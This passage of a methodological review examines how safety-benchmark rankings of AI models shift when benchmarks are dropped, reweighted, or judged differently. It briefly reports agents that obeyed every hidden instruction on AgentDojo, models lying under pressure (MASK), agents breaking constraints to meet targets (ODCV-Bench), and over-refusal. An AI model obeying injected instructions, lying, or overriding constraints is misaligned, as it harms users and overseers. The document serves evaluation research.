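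Neuhof and Benjamini tested both levels on simulated data. When some models were truly tied, bootstrap intervals for a single task contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the intervals based on pairwise tests. For predictions on new tasks, they compared their method with simply taking the lowest and highest ends of all the task intervals. In one set of simulations with ten models and 200 observations per task, they set α at 0.5. The results were:

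| Method | Tasks | Average width, in places | Ranks covered on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted positions | 20 | 4.1 | 79% |
| Sorted positions | 60 | 4.1 | 79% |
| Lowest and highest ends | 20 | 7.5 | 98% |
| Lowest and highest ends | 60 | 8.4 | 100% |

With this α, the method's guaranteed coverage is below 50%, so 79% is well above the guarantee. The task intervals are cautious, which makes the final range wider than necessary. Adding tasks would narrow a confidence interval for the average, but it doesn't narrow this range, because a model's results still vary from task to task. The lowest-to-highest range grows, since each added task is another chance of an extreme result. A minimum-to-maximum sensitivity range can grow in the same way as more lists are tried, so its width isn't comparable between boards whose compilers tried different numbers of lists.

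On real data, the researchers built ranges from 47 MMLU subjects and checked them on ten held-out subjects. All 15 models met the guarantee, but the guarantee was only 45%, so a range could miss more than half the time and still pass. They also applied the method to TabArena, which tests 44 prediction methods on 51 tabular datasets. Two of the leading methods had identical ranges for different reasons. One had uncertain ranks on most datasets, while the other had clear ranks on some datasets, but those ranks varied between datasets. More test data would help with the uncertainty but wouldn't solve the variation between datasets.

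The guarantee still depends on the new task resembling the old ones. On a refusal leaderboard, a new set of harmful requests might be similar enough, but the first agent benchmark probably wouldn't be. New kinds of test are often the ones buyers most want to know about.

### What published rankings report

Safety leaderboards don't appear to publish source-sensitivity intervals yet. Those that show any uncertainty usually show how much a score might change with different questions or scenarios. Some general leaderboards do the same. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, resamples the examples within each dataset and then averages across datasets, so its 95% intervals don't account for the choice of datasets.

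*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* contains the nearest published equivalent for safety. It plots the average rank of each of its 13 models, with a line from the model's lowest rank to its highest across evaluation conditions. The longest line, for a model fine-tuned for finance, spans nine places. The lines for another finance model and a medical model each span six. The ranks of the six most stable models have standard deviations of at most 0.78 places.

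These ranges are useful, but they don't measure source sensitivity alone, because the conditions differ in how answers are scored as well as in which benchmark supplies the questions. The study also leaves out one scorer that gave nearly every model the same result. Including it would probably have widened some ranges, because tiny differences would have decided the models' order under that scorer.

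## How far ranks move when benchmarks are dropped, added or reweighted

In October 2025, six well-known models ranked in nearly the same order on HELM Safety, the leaderboard built by Kaiyom and colleagues, whichever of its five benchmarks were included. The Future of Life Institute tabulated the scores below, and the last two columns are recalculated from them.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average | Without HarmBench |
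|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 | 0.9825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 | 0.9825 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.9800 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 | 0.9675 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 | 0.9650 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 | 0.9475 |

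Dropping a single benchmark never reverses the order of any two models. Dropping HarmBench comes closest. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tie, Gemini 2.5 Pro trails them by 0.0025, and the gap between first and last place shrinks from 0.14 to 0.035. The published scores have two decimals, so rounding alone could produce a gap as small as 0.0025.

HarmBench has a nominal weight of 20% but an effective weight of 82% for these six models. The order is stable largely because this one benchmark determines it. Removing any of the other four changes little, and removing HarmBench leaves four tests on which the models score nearly the same. If the compilers also dropped SimpleSafetyTests, Gemini 2.5 Pro would move from third place to first.

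Reweighting has a similar effect. BBQ tests for bias and the other four benchmarks are mostly about harmful requests, so someone compiling the ranking might reasonably treat bias as its own domain and give it half the weight. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then tie at 0.9775, and the other four models would keep their places.

AIR-Bench, a separate Stanford-hosted benchmark, gives the same order. It measures how often a model appropriately refuses, using 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute lists averages of 0.93 for GPT-5, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.48 for R1 and 0.40 for Grok-4. The matching order is some reassurance, but the two benchmarks would be expected to agree because AIR-Bench and HarmBench both mainly measure refusals. First place isn't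 secure on AIR-Bench either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 0.93 to 0.91 when the domain of system and operational risks, which includes cybersecurity, is left out.

### The same tests on newer models

Those six models are now old. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives May 2026 HELM Safety scores for eight newer models, whose order is less stable. The table shows how seven of these models rank on the full list and after each removal.

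| Model | All five | No HarmBench | No SimpleSafetyTests | No BBQ | No AnthropicRedTeam | No XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

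The same three models stay in the top three throughout. GLM 5.1 can rank anywhere from fourth to last because its scores are so uneven, with a perfect 1.00 on BBQ but only 0.46 on XSTest, which counts over-refusal as well as refusal. Dropping XSTest changes the leader, but that change is much less meaningful because GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 Max are then only 0.0025 apart.

The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is missing from the table because its BBQ score is 0.00. AIMS's *BBQ*, another entry in the Stanford catalogue, says the leaderboard runs this benchmark as forced multiple choice. The questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33, and a score of zero almost certainly means the scoring program couldn't read the answers. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four scores, so the zero seems to have been left out. Gemini ranks fifth of the eight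 models on that average and would rank seventh if the zero were counted.

Mistral Large 3's BBQ score of 0.14 is also below chance, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores only 0.49. AIMS marks BBQ as saturated across 81 models, but it has the largest effective weight among these seven models, 48%, against 33% for HarmBench. If some of the low scores come from unreadable answers, almost half of the ranking depends partly on formatting. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, which covers models released in 2026, also found that most models did well on refusal tests while bias scores varied widely, with Qwen3-VL scoring only 45% on BBQ.

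AIR-Bench no longer gives the same order as HELM Safety. GLM 5.1 ranks first on AIR-Bench, with a score of 0.94, but fifth of seven on HELM Safety. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.38 for the seven models, compared with 1 for the six older models. Most of the difference is due to GLM 5.1, and tau is 0.67 without it.

Adding an honesty benchmark changes the top of the ranking more than any single removal does. The same report gives scores on MASK, a test of lying under pressure where lower scores are better. Subtracting them from 100% gives 90% for GPT-5.5, 84% for GLM 5.1, 83% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62% for Qwen3.6 Max. Adding MASK to the five HELM benchmarks with equal weight puts GPT-5.5 first with 0.96 and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 0.94, while Qwen3.6 Max drops from first to third with 0.92. GLM 5.1 also moves narrowly ahead of Grok 4.3. The honesty test T has a similar effect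 in the invented example, except that here the compilers left honesty out from the start.

### Agent benchmarks that contradict each other

Refusal tests tend to agree with each other, so a ranking based mostly on them can look stable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared benchmarks that are much less alike. Of these, AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break legal or ethical constraints to meet a performance target.

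The W of 0.10 for these four rankings has a p-value of 0.94, which means that four unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Some of the individual reversals are dramatic (lower scores are safer):

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
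| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

AgentHarm had 50 tasks per model, compared with AgentDojo's 250. Fifty tasks are enough to confirm a reversal as large as Grok's: its 95% interval on AgentHarm runs from 0.60 to 0.84, while GPT-5.4's runs from 0.01 to 0.13. But the other models with AgentHarm results scored between 0.04 and 0.20, and even the best and worst of them have overlapping intervals. Much of their order could be chance, and random errors in the order lower W.

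The test for W is also weak with so few benchmarks. The team calculated W from four benchmarks, using the 11 models with complete results. With that much data, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28 between the rankings. The study could easily have missed weaker agreement.

InjecAgent barely separates the models, since ten of the 11 scored 0.00 and the other scored 0.02. Without InjecAgent, W is 0.19, recalculated from the published scores with tied models sharing a rank. W would average 0.33 for three random rankings, so the other three benchmarks still show no sign of agreement.

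The AgentDojo results imply that three of the most capable models obeyed every hidden instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. The researchers regard this as a real weakness in agents that follow instructions too readily, and cite as evidence that the model rankings are similar across four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces, with tau between 0.76 and 0.92. However, a scoring mistake that affected every workplace would produce the same agreement.

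If AgentDojo's scores were read in the wrong direction, and 1.00 was actually the safest score, W for the three benchmarks would be 0.60 instead of 0.19. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the best-known figure for disagreement between safety benchmarks depends heavily on this one benchmark, so the test is worth repeating.

### Dropping a large source

When a single benchmark combines several sources, dropping one can also move ranks. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested in *AcuityBench* whether 12 models can tell how urgently a person needs medical care, from monitoring symptoms at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The benchmark's 527 clear cases come from five datasets. The team removed each dataset in turn and compared the new ranking with the original.

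| Source removed | Share of cases | Kendall's tau | Largest move, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 47% | 0.85 | 3 |
| PMR-Reddit | 34% | 0.76 | 5 |
| Ramaswamy | 8% | 0.97 | 1 |
| Semigran | 6% | 0.97 | 1 |
| PMR-Synthetic | 4% | 0.97 | 1 |

The models' scores are shares of all cases, so larger sources have more nominal weight, and the three small ones could hardly have changed the ranking much. A tau of 0.97 means that only one of the 66 pairs of models swapped places, while removing PMR-Reddit, a collection of patients' online forum posts, reversed eight pairs. PMR-Reddit has fewer cases than HealthBench but affects the ranking more, probably because the models' accuracy on it varies more, from 37% to 85%.

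Removing the PMR-Reddit forum posts moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth, although its accuracy stayed at about 78%. The models that overtook it had scored lower on these posts than on the other cases, so their accuracy rose when the posts were removed. The models ranked third to sixth on the full set were also within two percentage points of each other, so a small change in score could move one of them several places.

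Claude Opus 4.7 came first and Llama 3.3 70B last in every version. Opus 4.7 led by six points on the full set, but by about half a point without the forum posts. Linzmayer and colleagues also gave the four levels of urgency equal weight, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that the rankings are broadly stable. That seems fair for the ranking as a whole, but a hospital choosing between the models in third and eighth place would have good reason to ask which patients the benchmark includes.

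### Dropping a redundant benchmark

One might expect a benchmark that duplicates another to be safe to remove. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, show that this is not always so, using version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of general capability with 4,576 models and six benchmarks. To measure how much the benchmarks overlap, they use what they call effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₖ²)

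Each v is the variance along one principal component of the scores. The result is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. For the six benchmarks it is 1.7, so they provide less than two benchmarks' worth of independent information. Sha and Zhao treat the number as a screen for redundancy, not an exact count of abilities.

The clearest duplicates are BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Their rankings have a correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. The ranking without MMLU-Pro has a tau of 0.95 with the original, and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. But the top model drops to fourth place, and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places.

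Removing MMLU-Pro loses little information but changes the weights. BBH and MMLU-Pro together had a third of the nominal weight, and BBH alone then has a fifth, so whatever they both measure counts for less. Adding copies of J to the invented example put A first because it gave more weight to what J measures. Removing the duplicate is probably an improvement, but it is likely to change the ranking.

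Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 sets of random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, the method described in the previous section:

| α | Typical weight of one benchmark | Share of draws with a new leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% to 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 10% to 23% | 19% |
| 1 | anything from near 0% to over 30% | 38% |
| 0.1 | often nearly all or nearly nothing | 63% |

Twenty-three models came first in at least one draw with α at 1. The usual leader ranks only 441st on MATH, one of the six benchmarks, so it leads because it is fairly good at everything. With thousands of models, many are also probably close to the top, so first place can change more easily than on a safety leaderboard with 10 or 20 models.

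In another test, they tried all 15 ways to keep four of the six benchmarks. Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and the full one ranged from 0.94 down to 0.76, and at 0.76 nearly 12% of all pairs of models swapped places. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than their weights do. This is plausible, since removing a benchmark is a bigger change than most compilers would make by reweighting. But they report tau for the removals and changes in the top-ranked model for the random weights, so their published results don't compare the two directly.

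### Similar tests that rank models differently

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 23 tasks on ten models. A single principal component explained 95% of the variance in the scores. They take this to mean that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way, so more tasks would add little information.

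Two pairs of tasks from the benchmarks CTI-Bench and AthenaBench ranked the models quite differently, even though the tasks in each pair cover nearly the same subject. In one pair, models judge how severe a software vulnerability is. Tau between those two rankings was 0.29, and some models moved by as many as five places out of ten. In the other pair, models identify who was behind an attack, and tau was 0.24.

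The 95% may be weak evidence that the tasks agree about which models are best. The table of scores had a row for each task and a column for each model, and the team standardised the columns. A single component can then dominate simply because the same tasks are hard for all the models. Suppose every model scores about 90% on one task, 50% on another and 10% on a third. One component would explain nearly all the variance, even if each task ranked the models in a completely different order. Standardising each task's scores across the models would better test whether the tasks agree.

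Differences in scoring explain much of the disagreement between the paired tasks. On attacks, CTI-Bench can give credit for naming a related group, whereas AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. On vulnerabilities, CTI-Bench reports an average error, where lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage, where higher is better. Unlike some other benchmarks, both also leave unreadable answers out of the total on certain tasks. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, got both right, and scored 100%. Its score on all 1,000 questions would be 0.2%.

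When Berriche and colleagues applied one set of procedures to all eight benchmarks, keeping the questions and correct answers the same, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On SecEval, the new order had a correlation of only 0.03 with the old one. Compilers who choose between benchmarks by subject may therefore be changing the ranking because the benchmarks are marked differently. Gemini's zero on BBQ could easily be a marking failure too.

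### What makes a rank stable

Dropping a benchmark reverses the order of two models only when the leader's advantage on that benchmark is larger than its total advantage across the whole list. Ranks are therefore stable when the benchmarks resemble one another, because the gap between two models is then roughly the same on each one. They are also fairly stable when the benchmarks differ but some models are far ahead of others.

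The summer 2026 index allows a rough comparison because it includes two more groups of tests: the six behind the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, and TrustLLM, which scores models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The table gives the largest change in rank after removing one test or category.

| Tests | Models with full results | Range of averages | Largest move, in places |
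|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, October 2025 | 6 | 0.84 to 0.98 | 1, into a tie |
| HELM Safety, May 2026 | 7 | 0.67 to 0.98 | 2 |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 | 34.8 to 69.3 (lower is safer) | 1 |
| TrustLLM | 8 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 3 |

The Center for AI Safety's tests are the least alike, but dropping any one of them moves no model more than one place, because the models' averages are far enough apart. Claude Opus 4.7 always comes first and Mistral Large 3 always comes last.

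A model can keep the same rank whichever benchmark is dropped and still come close to losing it. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points on average, or 45 points in total over six tests, and 42 of those points come from a test of whether models refuse hazardous virology questions. Without that test, Opus 4.7 leads by only 0.6 points on average. Its leave-one-out interval is a single rank, which makes its position look very secure. A leaderboard could show how narrow the lead can get by printing, beside the interval, the smallest lead that remains when any one test is dropped.

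GPT-5.5 ranks second and Grok 4.3 third on these tests, but their order depends on the weight given to Agent Red Teaming, a test of whether attackers can make agents misbehave. GPT-5.5 scores 49 points better on that test, while Grok 4.3 scores an average of 4 points better on the other five. GPT-5.5 therefore stays ahead if Agent Red Teaming gets at least 8% of the weight. Most people compiling a ranking would give it more than that, so the order is fairly safe, although dropping the test reverses it.

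TrustLLM shows that a model can move several places when others have similar averages. Five of its eight models average between 0.567 and 0.583. One of these five, GPT-5.5, ranks fourth when nothing is dropped, third when fairness is dropped and seventh when privacy is dropped. These ranks are very weak evidence of which of the five is more trustworthy, so it would be more honest to report them as tied.

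When benchmarks conflict, no choice of weights can produce a ranking that agrees well with all of them. Sha and Zhao prove this for two benchmarks. If their standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, then a weighted average with positive weights can't have a correlation with both benchmarks higher than

ceiling = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

An equally weighted average of two benchmarks has the same correlation with each, and giving one more weight lowers the correlation with the other. Equal weights therefore give the highest correlation that the average can have with both at once. For BBH and MMLU-Pro this ceiling is 0.99, so averaging them loses almost nothing. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, which puts the ceiling for either pair at 0.39. A ranking that averages refusal and over-refusal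 will therefore not closely resemble either one, and dropping either will change it greatly.

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models are compared, as Perlitz and colleagues also found. Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Among 188 better-known models it was −0.64, and among those of similar size (14 to 35 billion parameters) it was −0.68. Most capability benchmarks appear to agree when small and large models are compared together, because large models do better on nearly everything. Safety benchmarks could also appear to agree on a leaderboard that includes both carefully trained models and ones with few safeguards.

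## Telling benchmark choice apart from judging and sampling error

Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently even when the models behave the same way on both. Each benchmark has its own prompts and its own judge, so swapping one benchmark for another changes both. Suppose the compilers in the invented example replace the honesty test T with another, T2, whose judge accepts evasive answers as honest. The table shows A's and B's scores with each combination of prompts and judge.

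| Prompts | T's strict judge | T2's lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| From T | A 50, B 80 | A 75, B 80 |
| From T2 | A 54, B 80 | A 79, B 80 |

Replacing T with T2 raises A's score from 50 to 79 and puts A first overall, by 82.6 to 81.4. Most of this change comes from the judge. A would still lead, by 81.8 to 81.4, with T's prompts and T2's lenient judge, but B would lead, by 81.4 to 77.6, with T2's prompts and T's strict judge. Compilers who ran each benchmark only with its own judge would see only A's scores of 50 and 79, and would probably attribute the difference to the choice of benchmark.

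### Crossing prompts with scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell filled in a table like this for five real benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They split each benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer, which is the judge model together with its instructions and its threshold for calling a reply unsafe. They then applied every scorer to every set of prompts.

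They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three with their refusals removed, and six fine-tuned versions, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same replies, so differences between scorers can't come from the models. For one set of prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, the table shows the approximate share of replies that each scorer marked unsafe.

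| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Share marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 for breaking a usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate changed when they swapped either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. Swapping scorers changed the rate more for eight of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.05. They call this result "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small.

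These figures also measure variation in scores, not ranks. A scorer that adds 20 points to every model's unsafe rate produces a large standard deviation without changing the order. The ranks described earlier were stable for the safest and least safe models but spanned nine places for one finance model. Those ranks reflect changes to both prompts and scorers, so prompts may reorder the models as much as scorers do.

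Results from JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to the JailbreakBench scorer's strict threshold, but part of the reason may be that it marks few replies unsafe, and rates close to zero have little room to vary. Results on HarmEval's prompts depended most on the scorer. HarmEval's developers had selected these prompts with a toxicity classifier, which favours offensive wording over requests with a clearly safe or unsafe answer.

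In four of ten harm categories, model rankings correlated more strongly between benchmarks on the same harm than between different harms within one benchmark, but the margin was always small. For fraud, the strongest case, the correlations were 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within one. For privacy, they were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's rank on one benchmark's privacy prompts is a poor guide to its rank on another's. The benchmarks' categories match only by label, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this analysis as exploratory.

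Scorers disagreed most on prompts such as those that ask how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise an answer only if it gives steps a reader could follow. Scorers also disagreed on prompts about politics or race. Models often refuse these but still explain the subject, and scorers differ on whether that counts as a refusal.

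### Rewording the judge's instructions

The crossed study can't show which part of a scorer matters most. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* changes only the wording of the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' replies to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 wordings, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even among wordings that kept the same judging method and the same kind of role for the judge, its rate varied by up to 20.1 points.

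The rankings changed much less than the scores (mean tau 0.89) because a stricter wording tends to raise most models' rates together. To measure the reversals among the middle ranks, the paper resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two wordings ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6% of resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

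These percentages make the order look less stable than it was, since a resample counts even if only one of the 12 wordings gives a different order from the rest. On the full set of requests, Kimi was safer than Sonnet under 11 of the 12 wordings. The percentages also mix the effect of wording with the effect of which requests each resample included. MiniMax M2 was the safest model, or tied for safest, under every wording on the full set, yet the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 differed between wordings in 51.5% of resamples.

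The harmful rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points across the wordings, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so this alone would move the overall rate by about 10 points. Dropping those requests would probably make the scores much steadier. Stewart and colleagues also found that copyright requests measure something different, which is another reason to drop them.

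When the paper also used different judge models, mean tau fell to 0.74, but each judge model had its own wordings, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the wording. Differences in strictness between judges also vary by category. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), the judges were fairly close on violence, but Claude Haiku marked most replies unsafe in a category that included advice in regulated fields. A judge like that would lower the ranks of models that give such advice freely.

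### Test settings and ambiguous replies

Testers make other choices before judging begins. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied four of them: the prompt template, the randomness in the model's choice of words, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether testers read the answer from the model's text or compare the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. The study used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

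For each pair of models, the team found which one scored higher under most settings and counted the settings that gave the opposite result. For each benchmark, the table shows the pair with the largest share of reversals and how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared. The last two columns leave out the less conventional settings.

| Benchmark | Settings | Largest share reversed | Orders seen | Share reversed, conventional settings | Orders seen, conventional settings |
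|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 48% | 5 | 41% | 4 |
| BBQ | 48 | 44% | 4 | 41% | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35% | 5 | 44% | 4 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29% | 6 | 33% | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25% | 3 | 0% | 2 |

On XSTest, someone could choose settings that made a particular model look safest, and could also choose which model came last. But the method counts any lead, however small. With about 295 questions, the gap between two models that both score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points (treating their answers as independent), so some of these changes in rank may be between models that are practically tied. The study doesn't show that settings could reverse a large lead, or that larger models are equally sensitive.

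A benchmark's name and a description of its settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran one model through three popular testing packages with nominally the same settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ, partly because the packages compare different forms of the answer.

The order can also change after the judge has finished. On HELM Safety, a judge gives 1 for a safe reply, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for one in between. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters. They recomputed the rankings after counting ambiguous replies as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or leaving them out. Sixteen of the models had marks from two judges:

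| Measure | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous replies, GPT-4o as judge | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguous replies, Llama 3.1 405B as judge | 47% | 3% |
| Average range of a model's rank, GPT-4o | 7.44 places | 0.75 places |
| Average range of a model's rank, Llama 3.1 405B | 4.50 places | 1.19 places |

The judges directly contradicted each other on only 4% of the HarmBench replies. Most of their disagreements were about whether a reply was ambiguous. Small models often produce gibberish or go off topic, and such replies are neither harmful nor refusals. Shaik and colleagues found that judges marked far fewer replies as ambiguous for larger models on AIR-Bench, so judges probably disagree less on leaderboards of leading models.

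The ranking in the invented example is less sensitive to how evasive replies are scored. A quarter of A's replies on T are evasive. A averages 79.3 if these replies get half marks and 80.1 if the compilers leave them out. A's average exceeds B's 81.4 only if they get full marks.

### Whether the top model is really the best

Even with the benchmarks, judges and settings fixed, a finite number of questions leaves some doubt about the order. Separate error bars for each model are a poor guide to this doubt. Suppose the agent benchmark G has 400 tasks. A's 95% interval then runs from 65.5 to 74.5 and B's from 60.3 to 69.7, so the two overlap. But both models attempted the same tasks, and the error in their difference depends on how similar their results were:

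standard error of the difference = √((s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B) / n)

s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each model's results on individual tasks, r is the correlation between those results, and n is the number of tasks. If the models fail on unrelated tasks, r is 0 and A's 5-point lead has a standard error of 3.3 points. If they mostly fail on the same tasks and r is 0.8, the standard error is 1.5 points and the lead is clear.

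Error bars can also make the top model look more secure than it is, because the highest score in a long list is usually partly due to luck. Xu and colleagues estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 173 models and 500 tasks. Two models shared the lead with 79.2%, and luck had probably added 0.9 points. The two kept first place in only 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, respectively, and the method put 13 models in the leading tier. The record score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

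*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether the reported winner is the best model. On data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a capability ranking, the winner was the best model in only 0 to 58% of resamples of the prompts. This matters less if the winner is only slightly worse than the best model. A shorter safety leaderboard with larger gaps between models should identify the best model more often.

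To address this, the paper uses a confidence set, which lists every model that could plausibly be the best. Testers compare each model with all its rivals on the same questions and remove it only if some rival is clearly better, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The true best model stays in the set at least 95% of the time. On the calibrated data, these sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

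In the invented example, with 100 questions per benchmark and independent answers, B leads A by 1.9 standard errors, C by 3.0 and D by 6.4. A single one-sided test at the 5% level needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors, but a standard correction for three rivals raises that to 2.13, so the confidence set contains A and B. If the scores stayed the same with 400 questions per benchmark, B would lead A by 3.9 standard errors and be the only model left in the set. Removing the honesty test would still put A first, which the confidence set doesn't reflect because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling questions.

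The guarantee also fails if testers keep checking the results and stop once the order looks settled. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30 to 51% of runs.

The alternative method starts with every possible order of the models, including ties. For each pair, an imaginary gambler bets that one model will beat the other on the next question, and grows rich only if that model keeps winning. The method discards an order once the gamblers betting against it have, on average, multiplied their money by 20. It reports only what all the remaining orders have in common, and the chance that it ever makes a false statement is at most 5%, however often testers check the results. The list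 of models has to stay fixed, which is awkward for a leaderboard that adds models every month.

### Splitting up the error in a rank

A variance decomposition puts benchmarks, judges and questions into one formula. Suppose every model answers n questions from each of m benchmarks, and the same k judges mark every reply. The mark that one judge gives one reply is then

mark = overall average + model + benchmark + question + judge + (model × benchmark) + (model × judge) + (model × question) + remainder

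The terms in brackets are interactions of the kind described earlier, so model × judge, for example, is how much a judge favours a particular model. The separate benchmark, question and judge terms shift every model equally, so they cancel out when we compare models. That leaves

error variance = V(model × benchmark)/m + V(model × judge)/k + V(model × question)/(m × n) + V(remainder)/(m × n × k)

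where V is the variance of each term and the remainder is random from one mark to the next. More questions shrink the last two terms and do nothing to the first two. Only more benchmarks, or benchmarks that depend less on which model takes them, reduce the first term. Only more judges, or fairer ones, reduce the second. If each benchmark has its own judge, the first two terms merge, and compilers can't tell benchmark choice from judging without a crossed study.

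The generalisability coefficient, defined earlier, is V(model) divided by the sum of V(model) and the error variance. In the example, V(model) was 7.0 and the interaction between models and benchmarks was 203.9. With 100 questions per benchmark, chance in the questions explains about 16 of that 203.9. The other 188 comes from the benchmarks and their judges. Here is the coefficient for several designs:

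| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 5 benchmarks, 100 questions each | 0.15 |
| 5 benchmarks, unlimited questions | 0.16 |
| 10 benchmarks, 50 questions each | 0.24 |
| 50 benchmarks, 10 questions each | 0.50 |

Adding unlimited questions to the existing benchmarks barely raises the coefficient, while spreading the same 500 questions over 50 benchmarks more than triples it. This gain assumes that the new benchmarks resemble random draws from the same population as the old ones, which is doubtful for safety tests.

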